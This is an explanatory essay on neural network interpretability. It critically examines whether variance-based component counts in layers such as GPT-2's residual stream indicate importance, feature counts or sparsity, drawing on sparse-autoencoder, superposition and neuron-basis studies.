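*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) reports much worse results for GPT-2. After block 3 (a block is one transformer layer), two of the 768 directions in the residual stream held 90% of the variance. Salfati then kept only the leading components across blocks 3 to 8 and measured perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token, and a model with a perplexity of 47 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 47 equally likely tokens. The last column gives the increase in loss, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the perplexity to the baseline perplexity.

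| Components kept | Variance kept | Perplexity | Increase in loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 | 4.29 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 | 2.41 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 | 1.13 |
| 768 | 100% | 47 | 0 |

Keeping enough components to explain 99.9% of the variance triples the perplexity here, even though that threshold would normally seem extremely cautious. None of the usual thresholds would produce a usable model.

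GPT-2 differs from image classifiers partly because of its task. A ten-category classifier only has to preserve ten output scores, while GPT-2 scores about 50,000 possible tokens, and its output weights can respond to all 768 directions of the residual stream.

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, trained new classifiers to identify a sentence's language from the components of a language model's activations. They used translations of the same 1,012 sentences in ten languages. BLOOM-7.1B, SmolLM3-3B and the Qwen3 models had long runs of layers where two components held 98% of the variance. A classifier trained on those two did no better than chance, while one trained on all the other directions, which shared the last 2%, was right 96% to 99% of the time.

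Recovering the language from a layer doesn't prove that the model uses that information there. But a model has to track which language it is writing in, and in these layers it can't do so in the two leading components. Massive activations are a likely reason for the two-component spectra, since they occur in Qwen3-8B-Base.

### Testing the claim that variance is not importance

Salfati defines a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by its sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the activations move in that direction. To measure sensitivity, Salfati added noise along each component, with a size of 1% of the token vector's length, and recorded the change in the predicted probabilities. Averaged over tokens, sensitivity was roughly the same in all 768 directions.

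This finding seems to conflict with the paper's title. If sensitivity is equal in all directions, importance is proportional to variance, and the directions with the most variance are individually the most important. Salfati concludes that importance is spread broadly and that no direction is safe to discard. Both can be true only if many directions that are negligible individually have a large effect together. The last 512 components fit that description. Each holds on average 0.0002% of the variance, but removing all of them adds 1.13 to the loss.

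Equal sensitivity still doesn't explain how much the loss increases. For small changes, it would make the increase proportional to the discarded variance. In the table, the discarded share falls fiftyfold, from 5% to 0.1%, but the increase in loss falls less than fourfold. Something else must make removing the small components increase the loss more than their pooled variance suggests.

Massive activations are one possible explanation, because they can make a tiny share of the total variance a substantial share of the variance among ordinary tokens. If the two leading directions in GPT-2 hold 90% of the variance and reflect little besides massive activations, the other directions share the remaining 10%. Keeping 95% of the total variance then preserves only half of that 10%, keeping 99% preserves nine tenths of it, and keeping 99.9% still loses 1% of it.

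*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measures a more extreme case. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the rebuilt vectors accounted for 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1. The paper also gives direct evidence that the variance outside PC1 matters to the output. When the researchers passed PC1 through unchanged and trained the autoencoder only on the rest, substituting the rebuilt activations harmed the affected models' predictions up to 44% less.

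PC1 matters too, because attention relies on it. According to the researchers, Yu and colleagues found individual weights in 2024 that produce massive activations, and removing such weights can severely degrade a language model. A direction with enormous variance can therefore be essential to the model even if it carries almost no information about the input.

In a case study, *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) removed leading components one by one from selected layers of a language model as it answered a multiple-choice question. With the first component removed, the model answered directly instead of using its usual response format, and with the first three removed, it gave a rationale for each option. The fourth through tenth components had minimal influence. These results are consistent with the largest components mattering most individually,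 but a few sample responses are weak evidence for a general rule.

The other main possible cause of the damage in GPT-2 is errors that build up over several blocks. Salfati discarded components across six blocks, and the residual stream carries each error forward, so later blocks receive inputs unlike those they were trained on. In a related experiment, replacing the last block of Mistral 7B, a larger language model, with a linear formula raised perplexity by only 1.71. Replacing five blocks in sequence raised it by 151, and the formulas fitted steadily worse as the inputs changed. However, Raghu and colleagues compressed several top layers of an image classifier in a row, in one case to 35% of their original size, with hardly any loss. Projecting GPT-2 one block at a time would separate the effect of losing components from the effect of accumulated errors.

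The perplexity table also has no row for 256 directions chosen in some other way, so it shows that the 256 leading components are too few but not whether a different 256 would do better. The obvious comparison is with random directions, though directions ranked by their measured effect on the loss would be a better one.

Salfati compares two ways of choosing 128 directions at block 15 of Mistral 7B. The directions with the most variance had only 4% overlap with those that best predicted the output of block 31, the last block, according to canonical correlation analysis. If overlap means the average squared cosine, two random sets of 128 directions among 4,096 would have about 3%, so the two choices are almost unrelated. But correlation doesn't depend on size, so a direction that later blocks hardly alter will correlate strongly with the last block's output, even if it barely varies and has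 little effect on the next token.

Salfati's sample size is also a weakness. The fit used 8,192 tokens, and with 4,096 dimensions on each side, unpenalised canonical correlation analysis can find perfect correlations between unrelated tables. Salfati added a penalty that reduces this risk but may not remove it.

The share of variance that a set of components holds is still a poor guide to the loss from keeping only that set. But the GPT-2 results don't show that high-variance directions are unimportant, and Salfati's own measurements of sensitivity conflict with that stronger claim.

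### Counting directions by their effect

A researcher could avoid the problem by defining the count in terms of performance, for example as the fewest leading components that keep the loss within 5% of its original value. Harley and colleagues did something similar when they counted the components each classifier needed to reach 90% of its best accuracy. How the count changed with depth depended on the classifier. It rose and then fell for nearest class centre, and less clearly for nearest neighbours, but for the support vector machine it started very high and fell steadily. A projection test avoids this ambiguity because it uses the rest of the network instead of a separate classifier.

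Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, propose a count that does not use variance. They compute the Jacobian **J**, a table of how fast each of the model's output scores changes as each unit in the layer changes, and average **J**ᵀ**J** over many inputs. The eigenvalues of this average are squared sensitivities along perpendicular directions, just as the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are variances. Causal dimensionality is the entropy effective rank of these eigenvalues.

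In the ten-unit example, the squared weights are 1 for nine components and 100 for the tenth, so the causal dimensionality is 1.6. If all the weights were 1, it would be 10. The entropy effective rank of the variances is 5.4 in both cases. Causal dimensionality counts directions along which the output could change, whether or not the activations move along them.

By this definition, Salfati's finding of equal sensitivity would give GPT-2 a causal dimensionality close to its full width of 768. Sarkar and Deka also estimate a value near the full width for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at about 1,990 of 2,304 dimensions. Calculating the Jacobian in full would take thousands of passes through the model for each input, so they used an indirect method:

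1. Take seven sparse autoencoders for the layer, with between 16,384 and 1,048,576 features.
2. Score each feature by multiplying its activation by the slope of the loss with respect to that activation, and average the absolute value over 200 texts.
3. Set a threshold that the top 2% of features in the smallest autoencoder exceed, which is 328 features.
4. Count the features above the same threshold in the wider autoencoders.
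5. Fit a curve that rises towards a ceiling, and use the ceiling as the estimate.

The counts were 328, 240, 171, 532, 488, 763 and 1,427. Sarkar and Deka attribute the early dip to features splitting into weaker ones, and they fitted the curve to the last four points. The count rose 87% with the final doubling in width, so the ceiling of 1,990 is higher than any count they observed. One 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 4,225 and another from 545 to 5,130, although the true value can't exceed 2,304. The participation ratio of the scores, which needs no threshold, was only about 280.

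The method also counts features, and several features can point in nearly the same direction. With another family of autoencoders, which let more features become active per token as they got wider, the count reached 28,801 in the same 2,304-dimensional space. Randomizing the part of the autoencoder that decides which features are active raised the count from 328 to 3,040, although the language model hadn't changed. The autoencoders recovered none of the 50 known causal directions in an artificial test. Sarkar and Deka report these failures, along with a planned check on the choice of threshold that the method failed. The definition is useful, but the figure of 1,990 is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate.

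Their depth profile can't show whether causal dimensionality rises or falls, because they reset the threshold at each of eight layers from 1 to 23 so that the top 2% of 16,384 features would pass. This made the count 328 at every layer, and the same method also gave 328 for the larger Gemma-2-9B. The score needed to enter the top 2% fell twentyfold between layers 1 and 23. If they had used layer 1's threshold throughout, far fewer features would presumably have passed in the late layers, but that could reflect weaker effects per feature instead of fewer directions that matter.

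At layer 13, in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, PC1 holds 76.5% of the variance, so the entropy effective rank of the variances is at most 11. The same formula applied to sensitivities one layer earlier gives an estimate of about 2,000. The texts and methods differ, and the second estimate is very uncertain, but even its lower bootstrap limit of 545 is about fifty times 11. Most of the directions that could change this model's output therefore contribute almost nothing to a variance count.

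## What the count says about sparsity

If a network's component count falls towards the output, it is tempting to conclude that the deeper layers have sparser representations. Whether that follows depends on the meaning of "sparse", a word that researchers use for at least three properties:

- Low-dimensional variance, where most of the variance lies along a few directions.
- Neuron sparsity, where only a few units are active for any one input. Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, uses the word in this sense for both brains and AI systems.
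- Feature sparsity, where only a few of many learned features are active for any one input. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being written in French, that the network represents as a direction in activation space.

A low count means, by definition, that the variance of the activations is low-dimensional. Inferring neuron sparsity or feature sparsity requires other evidence.

### Rotation and neuron sparsity

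Rotating the activations changes which units are active but leaves the spectrum alone. Let C be the covariance matrix of the centred activation matrix X, and let Q be a rotation matrix. Replacing X with XQ changes the covariance matrix to QᵀCQ. If *v* is an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue λ, then

(QᵀCQ)(Qᵀ*v*) = QᵀC*v* = λQᵀ*v*,

so Qᵀ*v* is an eigenvector of the new matrix with the same eigenvalue. Any count that depends only on the eigenvalues therefore stays the same.

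A layer of four units shows how much can change. The right-hand column below is the middle column after a rotation and a shift of 0.5 in every unit. Centring removes the shift.

| Input | One unit active | After rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |

Both versions have three eigenvalues of 1/3 and one of 0. The average number of active units is 1 in the first version and 2.5 in the second. No activation is negative, so a ReLU layer could produce either.

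Suppose exactly one of *n* units is active for each input, with an activation of 1, and each unit is active equally often. The activations always add up to 1, so the variance is zero along the direction in which all units rise together and 1/*n* along every perpendicular direction. The spectrum therefore has *n* − 1 equal eigenvalues, even though no code with any activity could have greater neuron sparsity.

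At the opposite extreme, all the units have the same activation as each other for every input, and only its size varies. Then there is one component, although every unit is active. Two more codes complete the set for a layer of 512 units:

| Code | Units active per input | Components |
|---|---|---|
| One unit active, each equally often | 1 | 511 |
| The same unit always active, the rest silent | 1 | 1 |
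| All units rise and fall together | 512 | 1 |
| All units active and varying independently | 512 | 512 |

A low count is compatible with either extreme of neuron sparsity, and so is a high one.

In some parts of a network, neuron sparsity isn't a natural thing to measure. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, distinguish layers with a privileged basis, where something like an activation function makes the units' axes special, from layers without one. A transformer's residual stream has no privileged basis, so, as Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, there is little reason to expect sparsity in its individual units. They look for it inside the feed-forward networks, just after the nonlinear function, in the units that researchers usually call a transformer's neurons.

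Even there, other axes may be sparser in some respects. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) rotate the weights of feed-forward neurons in two language models to maximise the kurtosis of each direction's effects on the words in the model's vocabulary. Kurtosis is high when most values are near zero and a few are very large. The rotations recover sparse, interpretable directions from neurons that mix several concepts.

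### More features than dimensions

A layer with 512 units has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions. It can represent more features than that through superposition, in which the features' directions are not quite perpendicular. This causes interference, meaning that activating one feature slightly activates others.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks. In one experiment, each input was a list of 20 features, and the network had to squeeze them into five dimensions and recover them. Each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. If *x* is the list of features, the network computes

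*h* = W*x* and *x*′ = ReLU(Wᵀ*h* + *b*),

where the columns of W are the feature directions and *b* is a bias. Training reduces the squared difference between *x* and *x*′, with more weight on some features than on others.

Without the ReLU, the network learned only the five most important features, much as PCA would. The ReLU version did the same when features were usually active. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five, at first by giving pairs of features opposite directions.

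Suppose five features share two dimensions, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon and a bias of −0.31. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, its two neighbours receive cos 72° = 0.31 and the other two receive cos 144° = −0.81. After the bias and the ReLU, the output is 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the others. But if features 1 and 3 are both active with a value of 1, each gets 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, so the output is zero for both, while the output for the inactive feature 2 is 0.31. The arrangement works only if features are rarely active together.

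If the five features are independent and equally variable, PCA finds two equal variances, because the pentagon arrangement spreads the variance equally in every direction. It finds the same with three or a hundred evenly spaced features.

For a larger layer, suppose *m* independent features each have the value 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and feature *i* has a direction *w*ᵢ of length 1 in *d* dimensions. The covariance matrix is

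C = *p*(1 − *p*) Σ *w*ᵢ*w*ᵢᵀ.

The probability *p* only scales the whole matrix, so each component's share of the variance is the same whether features are active 1% of the time or half the time. The eigenvalues themselves are also identical at 1% and 99%.

The number of features has almost as little effect. If the directions are random and *m* is much larger than *d*, the sum is close to (*m*/*d*) times the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are all equal. The Marchenko–Pastur formula gives the remaining spread, with features taking the place of rows. For a layer of 1,000 units:

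| Features | Smallest and largest eigenvalue, relative to the average | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.47 and 1.73 | 909 |
| 100,000 | 0.81 and 1.21 | 990 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.94 and 1.06 | 999 |

A hundredfold increase in the number of features raises the participation ratio by a tenth. In theory, someone could infer the number of features from the spread, but only if the features were equally variable and their directions random. Sampling noise would also distort the estimate, since a sample of 100,000 tokens adds about as much spread as 100,000 features do.

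Real layers have sloping spectra because some features are stronger or more common than others, and because features occur together and have related directions. The slope depends much more on these properties than on the number of features or how many are active at once.

### Sparse autoencoders

To estimate the number of features, researchers need a method that uses more than the covariance matrix. The most common is the sparse autoencoder. The basic version, as Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, describe it, works like this:

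1. Multiply an activation vector *x* by a matrix, add a bias and apply ReLU. This gives a list *z* with one activation per feature, and the list is longer than *x*.
2. Rebuild *x* by adding up the feature directions, each multiplied by its activation. Call the result *x*′.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce |*x* − *x*′|² + λΣ|*z*ᵢ|. The second term penalises activity, so most features end up at zero for any one input.

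Some versions replace the penalty with a rule that keeps the *k* largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero.

Projection onto *k* principal components also minimises the squared error, but it uses the same *k* directions for every input, while a sparse autoencoder can choose a different set each time. For the code with one active unit out of 512, an autoencoder with 512 features could rebuild each input from a single feature, while PCA would need 511 components to rebuild them all exactly.

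*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compares sparse autoencoders with PCA on Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells. Its residual stream has 1,152 dimensions. Kendiukhov trained a separate autoencoder for each of the 18 layers, with 32 features active at each position, and found 82,525 features in use. Only 189 of them, or 0.2%, had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with any of the top 50 principal components of their layer. Kendiukhov concludes that the other 99.8% are invisible to standard linear methods such as PCA.

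This illustrates well how different the two descriptions can be, but the percentage is less impressive than it looks. There are only 50 components per layer, or 900 in all, so even if each one matched exactly one feature, the share of features matched would be only 1.1%. A feature can also fail the test while lying entirely within the top components. For example, an equal mix of the first three has a cosine of just 0.58 with each, so it would count as invisible, even though a projection onto those three would preserve it completely.

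The figure of 82,525 features is a total across all 18 layers, each of which has its own 1,152 dimensions. No single layer has more than 4,608 features, a limit Kendiukhov set by making each autoencoder four times as wide as the layer. Kendiukhov's claim that Geneformer packs in over 70 concepts per dimension therefore compares the features from all 18 layers with the dimensions of only one.

Separate evidence suggests that many of these features are meaningful. About half match known sets of genes or proteins. Kendiukhov also switched off 50 well-annotated features at layer 11, one at a time. For the median feature, this disrupted the output 2.36 times as much for the feature's own genes as for others. But plausible features alone prove little, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, because sparse autoencoders, like several other methods,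 can give convincing explanations even of networks with random weights. Feature counts, like component counts, therefore need an untrained baseline.

### Feature sparsity by depth

At a language model's embedding, feature sparsity is easy to work out. Each position holds exactly one token, so if each of the roughly 50,000 possible tokens counts as a feature, only one in 50,000 is active at a time. In Pythia-160M, the participation ratio falls from at least 22 at the embedding to 1.1 at layer 4. The inference would make layer 4 far sparser than the embedding, but by this definition of a feature no layer could be sparser than the embedding. (Broader features, such as "noun" or "past tense", would give a less extreme figure.)

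Geneformer allows a more direct comparison between layers because every autoencoder had the same number of active features. The share of variance each autoencoder reconstructed therefore indicates how well that number of features describes its layer.

| Layer | Variance rebuilt with 32 active features | Features aligned with a top-50 component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.9% | 41 |
| 4 | 85.3% | 13 |
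| 8 | 80.4% | 3 |
| 11 | 81.6% | 4 |
| 14 | 80.0% | 2 |
| 17 | 76.8% | 12 |

The deeper layers are slightly less sparse by this measure, since 32 features capture less of their activity. Kendiukhov found a similar but uneven decline in scGPT, another model of gene activity, where the share captured was 92.0% at the first layer, 85.7% at the eighth and 88.6% at the last. In Geneformer, the match between features and components also changes with depth, so using the component count as a stand-in for sparsity is risky even within one network.

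In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) instead counted dense features, those active on more than 10% of tokens, in autoencoders for each layer of Gemma 2 2B. The share of dense features had brief spikes in the first five layers, stayed stable from layer 5 to layer 23, and rose in the last two. Many of the dense features in those last layers raise or lower the probability of words that start with a particular letter.

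Dense features reflect something in the language model and aren't just an accident of training the autoencoder. Sun and colleagues tested this by removing the directions of the dense features from the activations at layer 25 and training a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of sparse features didn't have this effect.

One pair of dense features with opposite directions rebuilt most of PC1. The other dense features lay mostly outside the top five components, even though a direction in constant use tends to have a lot of variance, as the leading components do.

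Bereska and colleagues apply the formula for the entropy effective rank to autoencoder features, using each feature's share of the total activation over the whole data set. In small networks with known features, the result correlated with the true amount of superposition (*r* = 0.94). In the feed-forward layers of Pythia-70M, it peaked early and then declined, a pattern they compare with the intrinsic-dimension profiles that Ansuini and colleagues found in image classifiers.

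The number of effective features can fall without activations becoming sparser. If a layer uses 100 features equally often and equally strongly, the formula gives 100 whether one or fifty of them are active at a time. The Pythia-70M result suggests that later layers represent fewer features overall, but it doesn't show that fewer are active at once.

### Neuron sparsity by depth

Training often makes neurons sparser. *BitSparse* (2026) measured this in a language model with 162 million parameters whose activation function is the square of ReLU. At the start of training, about half of the neurons were inactive for a given input, as expected if random weighted sums are equally likely to be positive or negative. The inactive share quickly rose to 82%. In Nemotron-H-8B, a larger model with the same activation function, it was 93%. These figures are averages over the network, so they don't show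 a trend with depth.

*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports neuron sparsity by layer for language models trained with a penalty on activity. On average, fewer than 30 neurons per layer were active for each token. The first two layers had the fewest active neurons, followed by a pronounced hump in activity across the first half of the network.

Some older evidence from image classifiers supports the inference. Wang and Chen (2019), in *Neurons Activation Visualization and Information Theoretic Analysis*, found that fewer neurons responded to a given category in the deeper fully connected layers of small networks. They averaged the activations for each category, turned the averages into probabilities with the softmax function, and calculated the entropy, which fell with depth. But softmax is sensitive to scale. It turns activations of 2 and 1 into 73% and 27%,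 but 20 and 10 into more than 99.99% and less than 0.01%. The entropy would therefore fall if activations grew larger with depth, even if their ratios stayed the same.

Gurnee and colleagues measured how many neurons a language model uses to represent one feature. They trained classifiers to detect more than 100 features from the neurons in a single layer of a Pythia model, and limited each classifier to *k* neurons. In early layers, they found features spread over several neurons, each of which also responded to many unrelated phrases. In middle layers, some broader features, such as whether a text is Python code, each seemed to have a dedicated neuron.

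The component count in Pythia-160M shows the same trend, falling from the early layers to the middle ones. The causes are probably unrelated, though, because massive activations make the count fall, and they have no bearing on how many neurons represent Python code.

### More components and more sparsity together

The clearest evidence against the inference comes from ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 categories. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measured sparsity and component counts in the same layers of this network. Like Shultz and Elman in 1993, they analysed contributions to the output as well as activations. They calculated the contributions for 50,000 photographs using Integrated Gradients, which divides the score of the network's top category among the channels of a hidden layer.

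They measured sparsity with the Hoyer index. For *n* channels with contributions *c*ᵢ, it is

(√*n* − Σ|*c*ᵢ| / √Σ*c*ᵢ²) / (√*n* − 1).

The sparsity measure equals 1 if only one channel contributes and 0 if all contribute equally. The contributions were sparser than the activations at every layer, and their sparsity increased with depth. Melander and colleagues then averaged the contributions for each category and counted the components needed to explain 95% of the variance. That count also rose with depth, as did the corresponding count for activations.

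The code with one active unit shows how both can rise. If each category depends on its own small set of channels, any one photograph involves few channels, but 1,000 categories together need many directions. In support of this, switching off about 2% of the channels, chosen from contribution patterns linked to the category "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy for that spider and left other categories largely unaffected.

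ResNet-50's blocks widen from 256 channels to 2,048, which probably explains part of the rise in the count. Averaging by category removes all variation within each category, so the result doesn't conflict with Ansuini and colleagues' finding that intrinsic dimension falls within single categories. Even so, a researcher who inferred sparsity from these counts would get the direction of the trend wrong.

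### Whether single neurons have one main job

Most interpretability researchers have assumed that neurons don't each represent one feature, because many neurons respond to several unrelated inputs. Superposition was the leading explanation for this. If each neuron did represent one feature, neuron sparsity and feature sparsity would be nearly the same, and researchers could measure both by counting active neurons.

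*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, argued that the field had misread the evidence. Its author, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, preliminary audits suggest that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In this account, a neuron's apparently unrelated responses are mostly offshoots of its original job. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself".

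Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on how many weak activations the researcher includes and on what counts as one job. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports a more objective test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many small feed-forward networks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one role that greatly outweighed the rest, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some are mixed.

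*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a compatible result by examining what neurons add to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. For example, one neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It makes the word "John" more likely in both cases, so it has the same effect on the output even though the inputs seem unrelated.

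Even if nearly all neurons have one main function, superposition may still occur in the residual stream. A transformer's feed-forward layers usually have several times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so if every neuron added something different, their output directions couldn't all be perpendicular. The rotation argument also holds whether or not neurons have one main function. In the four-unit example, the version with one unit active has the same spectrum as the rotated version, even though only the first has neurons with a single function each.

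### Sparsity and effective rank across model sizes

One comparison does find low dimensionality and neuron sparsity together, but across models rather than layers. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, studied models whose activation functions rarely produce exact zeros. In each activation vector, they kept the largest values by absolute size until these made up a set fraction of the sum of all absolute values, and set the rest to zero. For example, if the values are 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 and the fraction is 75%, the first two stay and the other three become zero, so the sparsity is 60%. They then found the highest sparsity at which a model kept at least 99% of its accuracy.

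Larger models generally tolerated higher sparsity, and their activations had a lower effective rank relative to the layer's width. Szatkowski and colleagues interpret the lower rank as redundancy that makes the sparsity possible. This is reasonable, but larger models are also wider, and width alone could produce both results.

A larger model can be sparser by the share of neurons it needs but less sparse by their number. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to Goodfire, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

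### When a falling count does mean fewer things

The inference is partly sound, because a component count can limit how many things a layer represents. If *r* components hold all of a layer's variance, a linear formula can recover at most *r* independently varying quantities from its activations. Superposition can exceed this limit only with a nonlinear readout and occasional errors, and the toy models did so only when features were sparse. With dense features, the ReLU network stored no more features than it had dimensions. A component count is therefore most reliable as a count of features when the features are dense.

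It also helps to have evidence from outside the spectrum about what the components represent. In neural collapse, ten categories leave nine components, and researchers can check that these separate the category averages. In Shai and colleagues' transformer, the count came close to the predicted number, and varying the hidden processes one at a time showed which directions belonged to each. In cases like these, a fall in the count means that the layer represents fewer independent things, which isn't true of a fall caused by massive activations or narrower layers.

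A layer with fewer components or features is not necessarily sparser. A collapsed layer could have one active unit for each category or every unit active for every image, and a rotation would turn one into the other without changing the nine eigenvalues. Feature sparsity also depends on whether the researcher reports the number of active features or their share of the total. Suppose an early layer has 5,000 features, 50 of which are active for a typical image, and the collapsed layer has ten category features, one of which is active. The number of active features falls from 50 to 1, but their share rises from 1% to 10%.
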